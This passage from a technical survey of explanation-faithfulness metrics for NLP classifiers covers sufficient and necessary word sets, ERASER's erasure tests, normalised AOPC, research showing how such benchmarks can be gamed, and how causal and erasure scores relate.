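The experiments used tables and images, not text. In brain scans with several areas of bleeding, the sufficient sets covered one or two areas but never all, because one area could be enough for the classifier to detect bleeding. The necessary sets covered at least part of every area. In photographs of smiling people, the mouth was sufficient, but the classifier could still detect a smile without it, from features such as the eyes and dimples.

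A review with several damning phrases has a similar structure, so the same difference would probably appear in text. Testing this would require replacing many words at once without producing nonsense, which is harder than filling in part of a photograph.

### The cost of searching

LENS has to consider every possible set of words in a text. A ten-word text has 1,023 such sets, and a 100-word text has about 10³⁰. Watson and colleagues therefore looked only at reviews of up to ten words and reduced each spam email to ten parts, such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence.

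They call this limit "a feature, not a bug", because people struggle to use explanations that cite many causes. That is a good reason to prefer short explanations, but a long text can have one too. Restricting LENS to sets of up to three words would still leave 166,750 sets to test in a 100-word review. With 100 altered texts for each set, that would take almost 17 million runs of the classifier.

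The shortcut of starting with the full text and removing one word at a time, for as long as the remaining set is sufficient, can miss smaller sufficient sets. The Verhoeven review shows that the search may stop too early because a set can be insufficient even when a smaller set inside it is sufficient.

Bassan and colleagues prove that the difficulty extends beyond this shortcut. For neural networks, finding even one minimal sufficient set for a single prediction is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can find such a set in every case, or even guarantee a sufficient set within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible size. These results concern the worst case, so a search may still work well on many real texts.

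The problem is easier if the aim is to explain a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. When Bassan and colleagues average sufficiency over all the inputs, adding a feature never lowers it, so removing features one at a time does lead to a minimal set. This is useful for tabular data but less so for text, where the same position can hold unrelated words in different inputs.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) avoid the search by training a classifier to produce a sufficient set of words along with each label. Each training text goes through the network twice, once in full and once with only the chosen words. Training penalises wrong labels, labels that change on the second pass, and large sets.

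They compared this method, called SST, with Anchors and SIS, another search method, on film reviews. All three used BERT classifiers. The last two columns show how often the label stayed the same when masks or random words replaced everything outside the set.

| Method | Average time | Searches stopped after 10 minutes | Share of words in the set | Label kept with masks | Label kept with random words |
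|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 22 seconds | 20% | 1% | 40% | 89% |
| SIS | 15 seconds | 0% | 23% | 98% | 89% |
| SST, trained with masks | 0.001 seconds | 0% | 29% | 98% | Not reported |
| SST, trained with random words | 0.001 seconds | 0% | 50% | Not reported | 96% |

SST is thousands of times faster than the searches, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, its sets contain between a quarter and half of the review, which is a lot to read as an explanation. SST also explains only a classifier trained this way, so it can't explain the predictions of one already in use.

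## Measuring faithfulness by erasing words

Searching for sufficient sets takes many runs of the classifier, often thousands for a single text. An erasure test needs only one or two more runs, because it checks an explanation that another method has already produced. Erasure tests are therefore practical on whole datasets, but their scores are easy to misread, and researchers have proposed several fixes.

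### Removing one word at a time

The simplest erasure measure is the leave-one-out score, which is the drop in the predicted class's probability when one token disappears:

leave-one-out score of token i = m(x) − m(x without i)

Here x is the full text, and m is the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for the full text. Suppose a hate speech classifier gives these invented probabilities of "hateful":

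| Text | Probability of "hateful" |
|---|---|
| "I hate women" | 0.94 |
| "hate women" | 0.92 |
| "I hate" | 0.40 |
| "I women" | 0.30 |
| "hate" | 0.35 |
| "I" | 0.05 |
| Blank text | 0.04 |

The leave-one-out scores are 0.64 for "hate", 0.54 for "women" and 0.02 for "I". The scores for "hate" and "women" add up to 1.18, more than the full probability of 0.94, because removing either word alone eliminates most of that probability.

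The opposite problem arises when several words give similar evidence for the same label. If a film review praises the film in ten places, deleting one word of praise may barely change the prediction. Each word of praise then scores close to zero, although together they account for the label. Deleting them all at once solves this problem.

### Removing or keeping the whole rationale

DeYoung and colleagues built their ERASER benchmark around two measures of this kind. For a rationale r, the formulas are:

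- **Comprehensiveness** = m(x) − m(x without r), where higher is better.
- **Erasure sufficiency** = m(x) − m(r), where lower is better.

The invented probabilities give these results for two possible rationales:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Erasure sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "hate" and "women" | 0.94 − 0.05 = 0.89 | 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02 |
| "hate" | 0.94 − 0.30 = 0.64 | 0.94 − 0.35 = 0.59 |

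The two-word rationale does well on both measures. "Hate" alone has fairly high comprehensiveness but is far from enough to support the prediction.

For a rationale of one word, comprehensiveness is the same as the leave-one-out score. The erasure sufficiency of any rationale equals the comprehensiveness of the remaining words, since keeping only the rationale means deleting everything else. For example, the erasure sufficiency of "hate" and "women" is the comprehensiveness of "I" when "I" is the only other word in the sentence.

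### From a ranking to a score

The usual way to turn an attribution into a rationale is to take the k highest-scoring tokens. DeYoung and colleagues first set k to the average length of the human-annotated rationales in each dataset.

This rule has variants. DeYoung and colleagues take the words with the highest scores, whereas Sarpong and Commey describe taking the words whose scores are largest in magnitude, positive or negative. A word that counts strongly against the label would enter the rationale only under the magnitude rule, and deleting it would raise the label's probability and lower comprehensiveness.

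Any single value of k is arbitrary, so DeYoung and colleagues also average over several. They form rationales from the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and call the average the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC. For comprehensiveness, the formula is:

AOPC = 1/6 × the sum, for k = 0 to 5, of [m(x) − m(x without rₖ)]

The rationale r₀ is empty, and r₁ to r₅ are the five rationales from smallest to largest. If the drops are 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, the AOPC is 1.20/6, or 0.20. Each rationale contains all the smaller ones, so the top-ranked tokens affect every step after the first. An attribution therefore scores better if it ranks the most influential tokens highest.

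The percentages suit long texts better than short ones. In ERASER's film reviews, which average 774 tokens, the top 1% is about eight tokens. In an 18-token sentence, even 5% is less than one token. Researchers also choose different percentages. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of how removing parts of a language model affects explanations, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Averages over different percentages are not comparable, even for the same model and attribution.

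### ERASER's film reviews

ERASER's results for film reviews are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the two measures work in practice. All the explanations are for the same BERT-based classifier. The gradient method scores a token by how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent that token.

| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Erasure sufficiency (lower is better) |
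|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME did best on both measures. Keeping only its top words lowered the label's probability by an average of 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random words. The order of the methods in the middle depended on the measure, with gradients ahead of attention on comprehensiveness but behind it on erasure sufficiency.

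The random scores are an essential reference point, because the same value can be good on one dataset and poor on another. On e-SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs, LIME's erasure sufficiency was 0.389, which is better than the 0.487 for random scores but would be worse than random on the film reviews.

DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best possible measures, and they described the measurement of faithfulness as an open question.

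### Allowing for the blank text

Raw scores vary partly because classifiers give different probabilities to a blank text. The invented hate speech classifier gives a blank text a 0.04 probability of being hateful, while a film review classifier might give it a 0.50 probability of being positive. If the film review classifier's probability for the full review was also 0.94, erasing every word would lower it by only 0.44, compared with 0.90 for the hate speech classifier.

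Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use a correction that Carton, Rathore and Tan proposed in 2020. It divides each drop by the drop for a blank text and treats negative drops as zero:

- **Normalised comprehensiveness** = drop without the rationale ÷ drop for a blank text.
- **Normalised sufficiency** = 1 − (drop with only the rationale ÷ drop for a blank text).

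For "hate" and "women", normalised comprehensiveness is 0.89/0.90, or about 0.99, and normalised erasure sufficiency is 1 − 0.02/0.90, or about 0.98. If removing a rationale lowers the film classifier's probability from 0.94 to 0.50, the rationale's normalised comprehensiveness is 1, although the raw drop is only 0.44. Normalisation also reverses the direction of erasure sufficiency, so higher is better.

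The correction fails when a blank text gets the same label with equal or greater confidence, because the divisor is then zero. This could easily happen with "not hateful", the natural label for a blank text.

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses a simpler version of comprehensiveness that divides the drop in probability by the original probability. This avoids division by zero but doesn't adjust for the probability the classifier gives a blank text. The film classifier's score would be 0.44/0.94, or about 0.47, even though erasing the rationale lowers the probability as much as erasing the whole text.

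### Erasing words by degrees

Selecting the top k tokens also discards most of the information in an attribution. Suppose one method gives "hate" 0.9 and "women" 0.1, while another gives them 0.5 each. If both words are in the rationale, the two attributions get identical results.

Zhao and Aletras therefore proposed "soft" measures, which erase part of each token by randomly setting some of the numbers that represent it to zero. If a token has a score of 0.9, each of its numbers has a 0.9 probability of being erased for soft comprehensiveness, or of being kept for soft sufficiency. The measures apply to every token, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose k, but they require access to the inside of the model.

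To compare the measures, Zhao and Aletras used "diagnosticity", the share of cases in which a measure rates an attribution method's explanation above a random one. They tested five attribution methods on four datasets:

| Measure | Erasing whole tokens | Erasing by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft measures did better on average, but the results are poor for all four. Random guessing would score 0.5 if there were no ties. Ties count as failures, and treating negative drops as zero makes ties more likely, so the chance level may be somewhat lower. Nobody knows the correct explanations, so some of the attributions may also really have been no more faithful than random scores.

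Another weakness of the soft measures is that an attribution can get close to ideal results without showing which words matter. If it gives every token a score of 1, soft comprehensiveness erases the whole text and soft sufficiency keeps all of it. Attribution scores therefore need a common scale, such as a fixed total, before they can be compared fairly.

Zhao and Aletras also found a problem with choosing the rationale length that gives the best score. Scores for whole-token erasure tended to rise with length, while diagnosticity eventually fell. On one reading comprehension dataset, rationales containing 30% of the tokens scored higher than those containing 20%, but the measures distinguished real explanations from random ones less well at 30%.

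### Why raw AOPC cannot be compared between models

A perfect explanation of one model can score lower than a perfect explanation of another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two toy models that each add up the contributions of four features, which can stand for words. The words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the spread-out model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the concentrated model. Both models output 1 for the full text.

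The contributions are known exactly, so the correct ranking is too. Edin and colleagues remove the words one at a time, starting with the most important, and average the drops over all four steps:

| Words removed | Drop in the spread-out model | Drop in the concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are perfect, but the concentrated model scores higher on comprehensiveness because it relies on fewer words. For sufficiency, Edin and colleagues remove the least important words first, so a lower score is again better. The average sufficiency score is 0.50 for the spread-out model and 0.35 for the concentrated one.

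Comprehensiveness also depends on how a model combines words. Edin and colleagues compare a model in which either word of a pair is enough with one that needs both, much like the trigger-happy and strict classifiers. The best possible ranking of words for the "either" model has a comprehensiveness of 0.60, which is lower than the 0.65 for the worst possible ranking for the "both" model.

Their solution, normalised AOPC, uses the lowest and highest averages that any ordering of the words can achieve for that model and text:

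normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

For the correct ranking, normalised comprehensiveness is 1 in both models, as it should be. The calculation is (0.75 − 0.50)/(0.75 − 0.50) for the spread-out model and (0.90 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35) for the concentrated one.

The limits also vary widely in real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first but far below it for the second. Across five datasets, normalisation often changed the ranking of models but had much less effect on the ranking of attribution methods within a model. On AG News, a set of news articles, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods.

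Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compare raw AOPC between models and may need re-evaluation. Their argument also applies to *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, which uses drops in confidence to study models with and without some of their layers.

Normalisation takes a lot of computation because the number of possible orderings grows rapidly with the number of words, reaching about 479 million for twelve words. Edin and colleagues therefore offer an approximate search, which took about a minute for a 100-token text and ten minutes for a 512-token text. Keeping five candidate orderings at each step was usually enough, but AG News required 1,000.

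The search for the highest AOPC also produces a word ranking whose normalised AOPC is 1 by definition. Normalised AOPC therefore measures how close an attribution comes to the best possible result on the deletion test, but it cannot show that deletion is the right test.

### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can raise both scores without improving the explanations. Their method works because a text with its rationale missing, or a rationale by itself, looks different from an ordinary text.

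They put a wrapper around an existing classifier. The wrapper contains a second BERT model, trained to recognise which kind of text it has received, and responds accordingly:

- **An original text:** it passes the text to the classifier and returns the usual output.
- **A rationale alone:** it returns a probability of 1 for the label that the rationale supports.
- **A text without its rationale:** it returns a probability of 0 for the original label and 1 for another label.

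If the detector makes no mistakes, every ordinary text gets the same prediction and the same explanation as before. Only the outputs for the altered texts change, and the erasure tests use those outputs.

The table shows results for film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the full text. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the table uses ERASER's sign, so lower sufficiency scores are better.

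| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | With the wrapper | Erasure sufficiency | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Random explanations with the wrapper scored better on comprehensiveness than LIME did without it. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4.

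Comprehensiveness improved far more than erasure sufficiency because it had more room to improve. Without the wrapper, the classifier still gave the original label an average probability of 77.7% after the rationale was erased. With only the rationale, the probability was already 85.8%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average gains were 0.63 for comprehensiveness and 0.20 for erasure sufficiency.

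The disguise was imperfect on two other datasets, where the detector sometimes mistook an original text for an altered one and the F1 score fell by up to 1.5 points.

Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a test designed to avoid the problem of unfamiliar texts. EVAL-X gives the explanation to a separate model that has learned to classify texts with random words missing, and checks whether that model can recover the label. For their explanations, Hsia and colleagues chose words that were common in training texts with the predicted label and rare in the others. With ten such words per film review, the separate model was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier on full reviews. This was close enough to pass, although the explanations used nothing from the classifier except its predicted label.

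On complete texts, the wrapped and unwrapped models behave the same way and have the same explanations, yet erasure tests give them very different scores. The wrapper does create a new model, and the scores correctly describe how this model reacts to missing words. But people want to know how a model handles the complete texts they give it.

### What the scores are still good for

The wrapper works only if someone controls the classifier and adapts it to the test. An auditor comparing several attribution methods on one ordinary classifier does not face this problem, and Edin and colleagues found that normalisation affects this kind of comparison least. Stripped texts may still produce misleading results if they are unlike the training data, even when no one games the test.

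The scores are much weaker evidence when a developer has trained a model to do well on them. For example, the self-explaining classifier SST learns to keep its label when given only the words it selected. A high share of unchanged labels then shows that the training worked, but not necessarily that the model relies on those words when given the whole text.

Even on one fixed model, comprehensiveness and erasure sufficiency can rank explanations in opposite orders, as they did for attention and gradients in ERASER. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible and argue that neither measure need be wrong. Highlighting a set of words could mean either that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to support it, which erasure sufficiency tests.

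They describe any such test in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine the results. The right choices depend on what the explanation is for. If a platform tells a user that it removed a post because of certain words, the user will probably infer that the post would have been acceptable without them. Comprehensiveness comes closer to testing that inference. If a moderator reads only the highlighted words, erasure sufficiency is more relevant.

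Shanklin and colleagues apply the idea to credit decisions. Lenders in the United States must give the principal reasons when they refuse a loan, and under official guidance they may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant. The purpose of giving reasons helps justify this comparison, because applicants who want to know where they fell short would learn little from a comparison with a blank application. The law leaves some choices open, including the exact method for selecting reasons.

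### Counting changed labels

Some researchers use a simpler measure, checking whether the label changes rather than how far its probability drops. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses this approach to compare explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases. Comprehensiveness is the share of tests in which the label changes after masks replace the highlighted words. The sufficiency test masks everything else and checks whether the label stays the same.

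A pair of phrases covers more words than a single token, so masking it would usually have a larger effect. Sun therefore masks the same number of distinct tokens for each type of explanation.

The experiments used two language models, two datasets and three attribution techniques, giving 12 comparisons. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven and pairs of tokens in the other five. Pairs of phrases had the best sufficiency in seven. Sun attributes this to the neighbouring words that phrases include, which do little to change the label but make the remaining text more meaningful.

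The direction of sufficiency is also confusing here. Sun's formula gives 1 when the label stays the same, so a higher value should be better, but the result captions describe lower values as better.

Label changes are easy to understand and do not depend on how confident a model tends to be. But they do not reflect drops in probability too small to change the label. The wrapper changes the label whenever it detects that the rationale is missing, so it would also defeat this version.

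### Whether sufficient rationales help a model learn

If a rationale contains enough information for a prediction, pointing it out during training might help a model learn the task. Kamp and colleagues tested this with rationales that people had marked. They trained four small language models on 14 versions of tasks such as recognising arguments and hate speech, and added a penalty to the usual training when a model's attention did not match the marked words.

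The extra guidance improved average performance on six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. It helped most clearly when BERT had to recognize arguments on unfamiliar topics, where the F1 score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

Erasure sufficiency did not reliably predict which datasets the guidance would help. Datasets with lower values were expected to gain more. For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency and gain was −0.49, in the expected direction but not statistically significant. For the other three models, it was weak or absent.

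The results for individual texts were even less encouraging. Kamp and colleagues compared the 10% of texts with the highest erasure sufficiency, whose rationales should be the least informative, with the 10% with the lowest. On the task where guidance helped BERT most, the guided model was 62 percentage points more accurate on the first group. They take this as support for reading the measure as "contextual impact" rather than as a sign of a weak rationale.

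Part of this gap may come from how the drop is calculated. In their worked example, Kamp and colleagues measure the probability of the correct label. If they do so throughout, a misclassified text starts with a low probability, which can't drop much further. Texts with large drops would then tend to be ones that the model classifies correctly, whatever the quality of their rationales.

They also compared two ways of combining several people's markings of the same hateful posts. Including every word that anyone had marked gave lower erasure sufficiency than including only the words that everyone had marked, and it usually helped the models more. But the larger rationales keep more of the original text, so the drop would probably be smaller even if the extra words were not especially informative.

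## Where causal scores and erasure scores agree and differ

Causal scores and erasure scores both come from changing a text, rerunning the classifier and comparing the outputs. They are almost the same for a single word in a single text, so starting with that case makes it easier to see how each difference between them affects the result.

### Shrinking the context distribution to one text

The necessity score of a word is the probability that the label changes when the word changes, over a set of similar texts. Suppose the set contains only the original text, and "changing" the word means deleting it. The score is then 1 if deleting the word changes the label and 0 if it doesn't.

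With two labels, the label changes when the probability of the predicted class falls below 1/2. For word i in text x, necessity is therefore 1 when

m(x) − m(x without i) > m(x) − 1/2

where m is the probability of the original label. The left side is the leave-one-out score, so the necessity score has become a leave-one-out score with a cut-off at m(x) − 1/2.

The sufficiency score reduces in a similar way. Its definition starts from texts that have neither the word nor the label, and measures how often putting the word in produces the label. If the experimenter deletes everything, the only such text is the blank one, and putting the word back gives a one-word text. Sufficiency is 1 if the classifier gives this one-word text the original label, which happens when

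m(x) − m(word alone) < m(x) − 1/2

The left side is now the erasure sufficiency of a one-word rationale. This drop has to be below the same cut-off instead of above it, which is why a more sufficient word has a higher causal score but a lower erasure score.

In the invented example from earlier, "I hate women" has a 0.94 probability of being hateful, so the cut-off is 0.44. Suppose also that "women" alone gets 0.28.

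| Word | Leave-one-out score | Necessity at this text | Erasure sufficiency | Sufficiency at this text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hate" | 0.64 | 1 | 0.59 | 0 |
| "women" | 0.54 | 1 | 0.66 | 0 |
| "I" | 0.02 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |

The two sufficiency scores no longer match if the classifier already gives the blank text the original label. The causal definition then has no text to start from, so there is no causal score. Erasure sufficiency still produces a score, probably a favorable one, because almost any word will appear to be enough.

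Some researchers already use measures from this overlap. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) counts label changes, as Sun's study does, rather than measuring drops in probability. When an explanation consists of one word, the paper's version of comprehensiveness is that word's necessity score computed on a single text.

The estimator that Balkır and colleagues use also includes texts in which only the target word changes or only the target word remains. It gives these texts the highest weight, but their share of the total weight shrinks quickly as texts get longer. If every subset of tokens is equally common, the text in which only the target changes accounts for 43% of the weight in a three-token sentence, about 10% in a six-token sentence and 1% in a ten-token sentence.

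### Six differences

Away from this special case, the two families usually differ in six ways:

| | Causal scores | Erasure scores |
|---|---|---|
| What gets the score | A word | An explanation |
| What the test targets | One word | A set of words |
| Contexts | Many similar texts | One text |
| Result recorded | Whether the label changes | Change in probability |
| What fills the place | Plausible wording | Nothing |
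| Good value for sufficiency | High | Low |

Several of these differences come from common practice, not from the definitions. For example, the 2024 framework above records label changes in an erasure test. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) measures comprehensiveness by swapping in the internal representation of a different input instead of leaving gaps.

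*Explaining by Removing* sorts explanation methods by three choices: how they remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the effects. Most of the differences in the table come from one of these choices. The exception is what each method scores, which affects how to interpret the rest of the table.

A necessity score describes the classifier and does not depend on an explanation method such as LIME or SHAP. Comprehensiveness evaluates an explanation produced by another method, so a low value has two possible causes. The explanation may have missed the important words, or the classifier may have no small group of words whose removal matters much. Comparing the value with the result for random words, or with the best result any ranking could achieve, helps distinguish the two causes.

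### Comprehensiveness as joint necessity

Researchers often treat "comprehensiveness" as another name for necessity, and there is a good case for this when a set of words is taken together. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* counts a set as necessary if the output without it is close to a baseline output. If the baseline is the output for a blank text, and the probability doesn't fall below it, comprehensiveness and the remaining distance to the baseline add up to the full drop between the original text and the blank one. For "hate" and "women", the full drop is 0.90, comprehensiveness is 0.89 and the remaining distance is 0.01. Within one text, the set with the highest comprehensiveness is therefore the most necessary set by that definition.

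A set of words can be necessary even if no single word in it is. For example, a classifier that flags every comment containing an insult would flag "You idiot, you moron". Deleting either insult leaves the other, so the comment is still flagged, but deleting both removes the flag. If the classifier outputs only 1 or 0, each insult has a leave-one-out score of 0, while the pair has a comprehensiveness of 1, the highest possible.

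In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) tested a film review classifier on sentences averaging 19 words. Deleting the word with the largest leave-one-out score changed the label in only 26.4% of the sentences. Because the classifier has two labels, if that deletion doesn't change the label, no other single deletion will. Nearly three quarters of the sentences therefore contained no word that was necessary in this sense. Even with the best ranking they tried, they had to delete an average of 25.2% of the words to change the label, or about five words in a 19-word sentence.

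The strict classifier, which needs both "hate" and "women", and the trigger-happy one, which needs only one of them, show what else a score for a whole set can hide. These are the erasure scores for "I hate women":

| Rationale | Classifier | Comprehensiveness | Erasure sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hate" | Strict | 1 | 1 |
| "hate" | Trigger-happy | 0 | 0 |
| "hate" and "women" | Strict | 1 | 0 |
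| "hate" and "women" | Trigger-happy | 1 | 0 |

The pair gets perfect erasure scores under both rules, but the scores for "hate" alone differ. Under the strict rule, which requires both words, deleting "hate" removes the flag, and keeping only "hate" does not preserve it. Under the trigger-happy rule, which requires just one, the flag remains in both tests. Erasure can therefore distinguish two rules that SHAP cannot, provided the experimenter tests the words individually as well as together.

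Joint necessity is also easy to inflate with unneeded words. Adding "I" to the rationale "hate" and "women" raises comprehensiveness from 0.89 to 0.90 and improves erasure sufficiency from 0.02 to 0, although "I" hardly affects the classifier. DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as measuring whether the rationale includes all the features needed for the prediction, which doesn't show whether every word in the rationale is needed. Limiting the rationale's length discourages padding, but finding the unneeded words requires testing smaller sets of words.

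Sufficient sets and necessary sets can differ too, as "hate" and the full pair do under the trigger-happy rule. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proves that they must share at least one feature if the sufficient set remains sufficient whatever other features are added, and if both sets meet their targets closely enough. If they shared none, deleting the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set in place, so the output would have to stay near its original value and fall to the baseline at the same time.

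### One text or many

That condition fails in the Verhoeven review that Watson and colleagues studied. "Choose" alone was enough for the negative label, but replacing any one of "better", "choose", "paul" or "even" in the full review made the label positive.

"Choose" is therefore both perfectly necessary and perfectly sufficient by the two single-text tests. A sufficiency score averaged over all the altered versions would be below 1, because some of them keep "choose" but lose the negative label.

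Averaging over texts can also reveal a word's influence when its score on a single text is 0. On the single text "I hate women", "hate" has a necessity of 0 under the trigger-happy rule and a sufficiency of 0 under the strict rule. Both scores were 1/2 in the earlier calculation, where half of the texts contained "women".

The same thing happens with redundant insults. "Idiot" is necessary in every similar comment that has no other insult. If a classifier has n trigger words, and each appears independently in half of the texts, the necessity score of each is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, or 1/2 with two trigger words and 1/8 with four. The score shrinks with more substitutes but doesn't reach zero.

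Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that neural networks often process similar texts differently, even when they give them the same label. A score averaged over many variants of a text may therefore be wrong for the original. This matters more to someone appealing against the removal of one comment than to someone deciding whether to deploy the classifier, who has good reason to prefer the average.

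### Labels and probabilities

Removing a word can change the predicted probability a lot without changing the label. Suppose a classifier gives "You pathetic idiot" a 0.97 probability of being abusive and "You idiot" 0.62. The leave-one-out score of "pathetic" is 0.35, but its necessity at this text is 0 because the label stays the same.

In a borderline text, a word can instead have a small leave-one-out score and high necessity. If a comment has a probability of 0.52 and deleting "really" lowers it to 0.48, the leave-one-out score of "really" is only 0.04, but its necessity is 1. Both scores are accurate. If a platform removes every comment above 0.50, this one would have stayed up without "really", but the word would be a poor guide to what the classifier usually responds to.

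Averaging over many texts reduces this conflict, because the texts differ in how close they are to the threshold. A word with a small effect changes the label only in the few borderline texts, so it changes fewer labels than a word with a large effect. Watson and colleagues make the general point that yes-or-no outcomes can approximate a continuous quantity over repeated trials.

With only one text, a label change is a crude measure. Ju and colleagues note that in a task with two labels, even random reasoning would produce the same label half the time. Chen and colleagues count any change in the output above a threshold as an event, whether or not the label changes. They choose the threshold and the neighbourhood of similar inputs to maximise the combined probability of necessity and sufficiency, so the threshold can vary from one feature to another.

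### Gaps, substitutes and signs

Deleting a word can leave an unfinished sentence, as when "I hate women" becomes "I hate". If the classifier's predicted probability then falls, the reason may be that "women" mattered, that the sentence is now incomplete, or both. Replacing "women" might instead give "I hate surprises", a sentence people do write, but the probability may then change because of "surprises". Averaging over many substitutes reduces the influence of any one of them.

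The opposite signs make results easy to misread, although they don't change the experiment. Under the strict rule, "hate" scores 1 on both measures, which is the best possible value for comprehensiveness and the worst for erasure sufficiency. Edin and colleagues calculate both measures from the same kind of average, so the lowest average that any ordering of the words can achieve is the best possible value for erasure sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness.

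The same result can show sufficiency or necessity, depending on what is treated as the cause. Chen and colleagues treat changing a feature, rather than its presence, as the cause. In their terms, if changing a feature reliably changes the output, the change is *sufficient*. Balkır and colleagues would count the same result as evidence that the feature is *necessary*.

### Judging an attribution by the operation that produced it

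The overlap between the two families causes a problem when researchers use erasure tests to compare attribution methods, because some of these methods also use erasure. Occlusion, for example, gives each word its leave-one-out score. A common test deletes each word in turn and calculates the rank correlation between the resulting drops and the attribution. For occlusion, this test compares leave-one-out scores with themselves, so the result would be perfect on any classifier. Zhou and Shah report a correlation of 1.000 for occlusion and 0.527 for LIME, the next best method.

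Ju and colleagues argue that any test that alters words and measures the output is itself an attribution method. For example, comprehensiveness with a single deleted token is the leave-one-out score. Using such a test to evaluate another attribution method therefore measures how similar the two methods are. Calling that similarity faithfulness assumes that the method inside the test is already correct. Ju and colleagues could make any of three attribution methods score best by changing how the test altered words.

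Zhou and Shah search directly for the word ranking with the best erasure scores, which they define as the largest difference between comprehensiveness and erasure sufficiency. They try each word as the most important and keep the 100 best candidates. They then try every possible next word for each candidate, and continue this way until they have ranked the whole sentence.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Erasure sufficiency |
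|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search was slightly faster than LIME. Occlusion did much worse here than on the correlation test, probably because deleting one word at a time misses words that can substitute for each other.

The two papers draw opposite conclusions from the same circularity. Ju and colleagues want researchers to stop ranking attribution methods with these tests. Zhou and Shah reason that if the erasure scores measure the quality of an explanation, people should use the search instead of LIME or SHAP.

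Deciding between these views requires a test with known correct answers. Zhou and Shah compare erasure tests with ordinary accuracy tests, in which researchers check a classifier against labels it cannot see. An erasure test has no hidden information, because an attribution method can run exactly the same queries as the test.

To know which words a classifier relied on, the researchers gave film reviews random labels and then planted clues that revealed the label, so the classifier could do well only by using the clues. In one version they inserted a single word, such as "terrible" or "excellent". In another they inserted a whole sentence, but only for one of the two labels. In a third they replaced every "a", "an" and "the" with "a" for one label and with "the" for the other. The table shows what share of the k top-ranked words were clue words, where k is the number of clue words in the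 text.

| Method | Inserted word | Inserted sentence | Changed common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Optimising the erasure scores worked very well when the clue was inserted text, which deletion can undo exactly. The advantage disappeared when the clue was a choice between words, such as "the" and "a". Deleting "the" does not turn it into "a", so deletion never produces a text typical of the other label. A necessity score based on replacements could include that swap, although Zhou and Shah did not test one.

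These results support a position between those of the two papers. High erasure scores are evidence that an explanation has found influential words, but only where deletion can reveal that influence. Planted clues are also limited, because they test only the faults that researchers know how to plant.

Testing causal scores with the same operation that produced them would be just as circular. Mothilal and Tan, for instance, also used their counterfactual programs to produce attributions, by counting how often a program changed each feature to alter the prediction. On the German-Credit data, the attributions from the program that looks for varied changes had a correlation below 0.25 with those from LIME and SHAP. If the same program were used to evaluate all three, its own attributions would have an advantage. Balkır and colleagues avoid some of this circularity by checking their scores against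 a classifier's errors on sentences that people wrote.

### Auditing, debugging and comparing explanations

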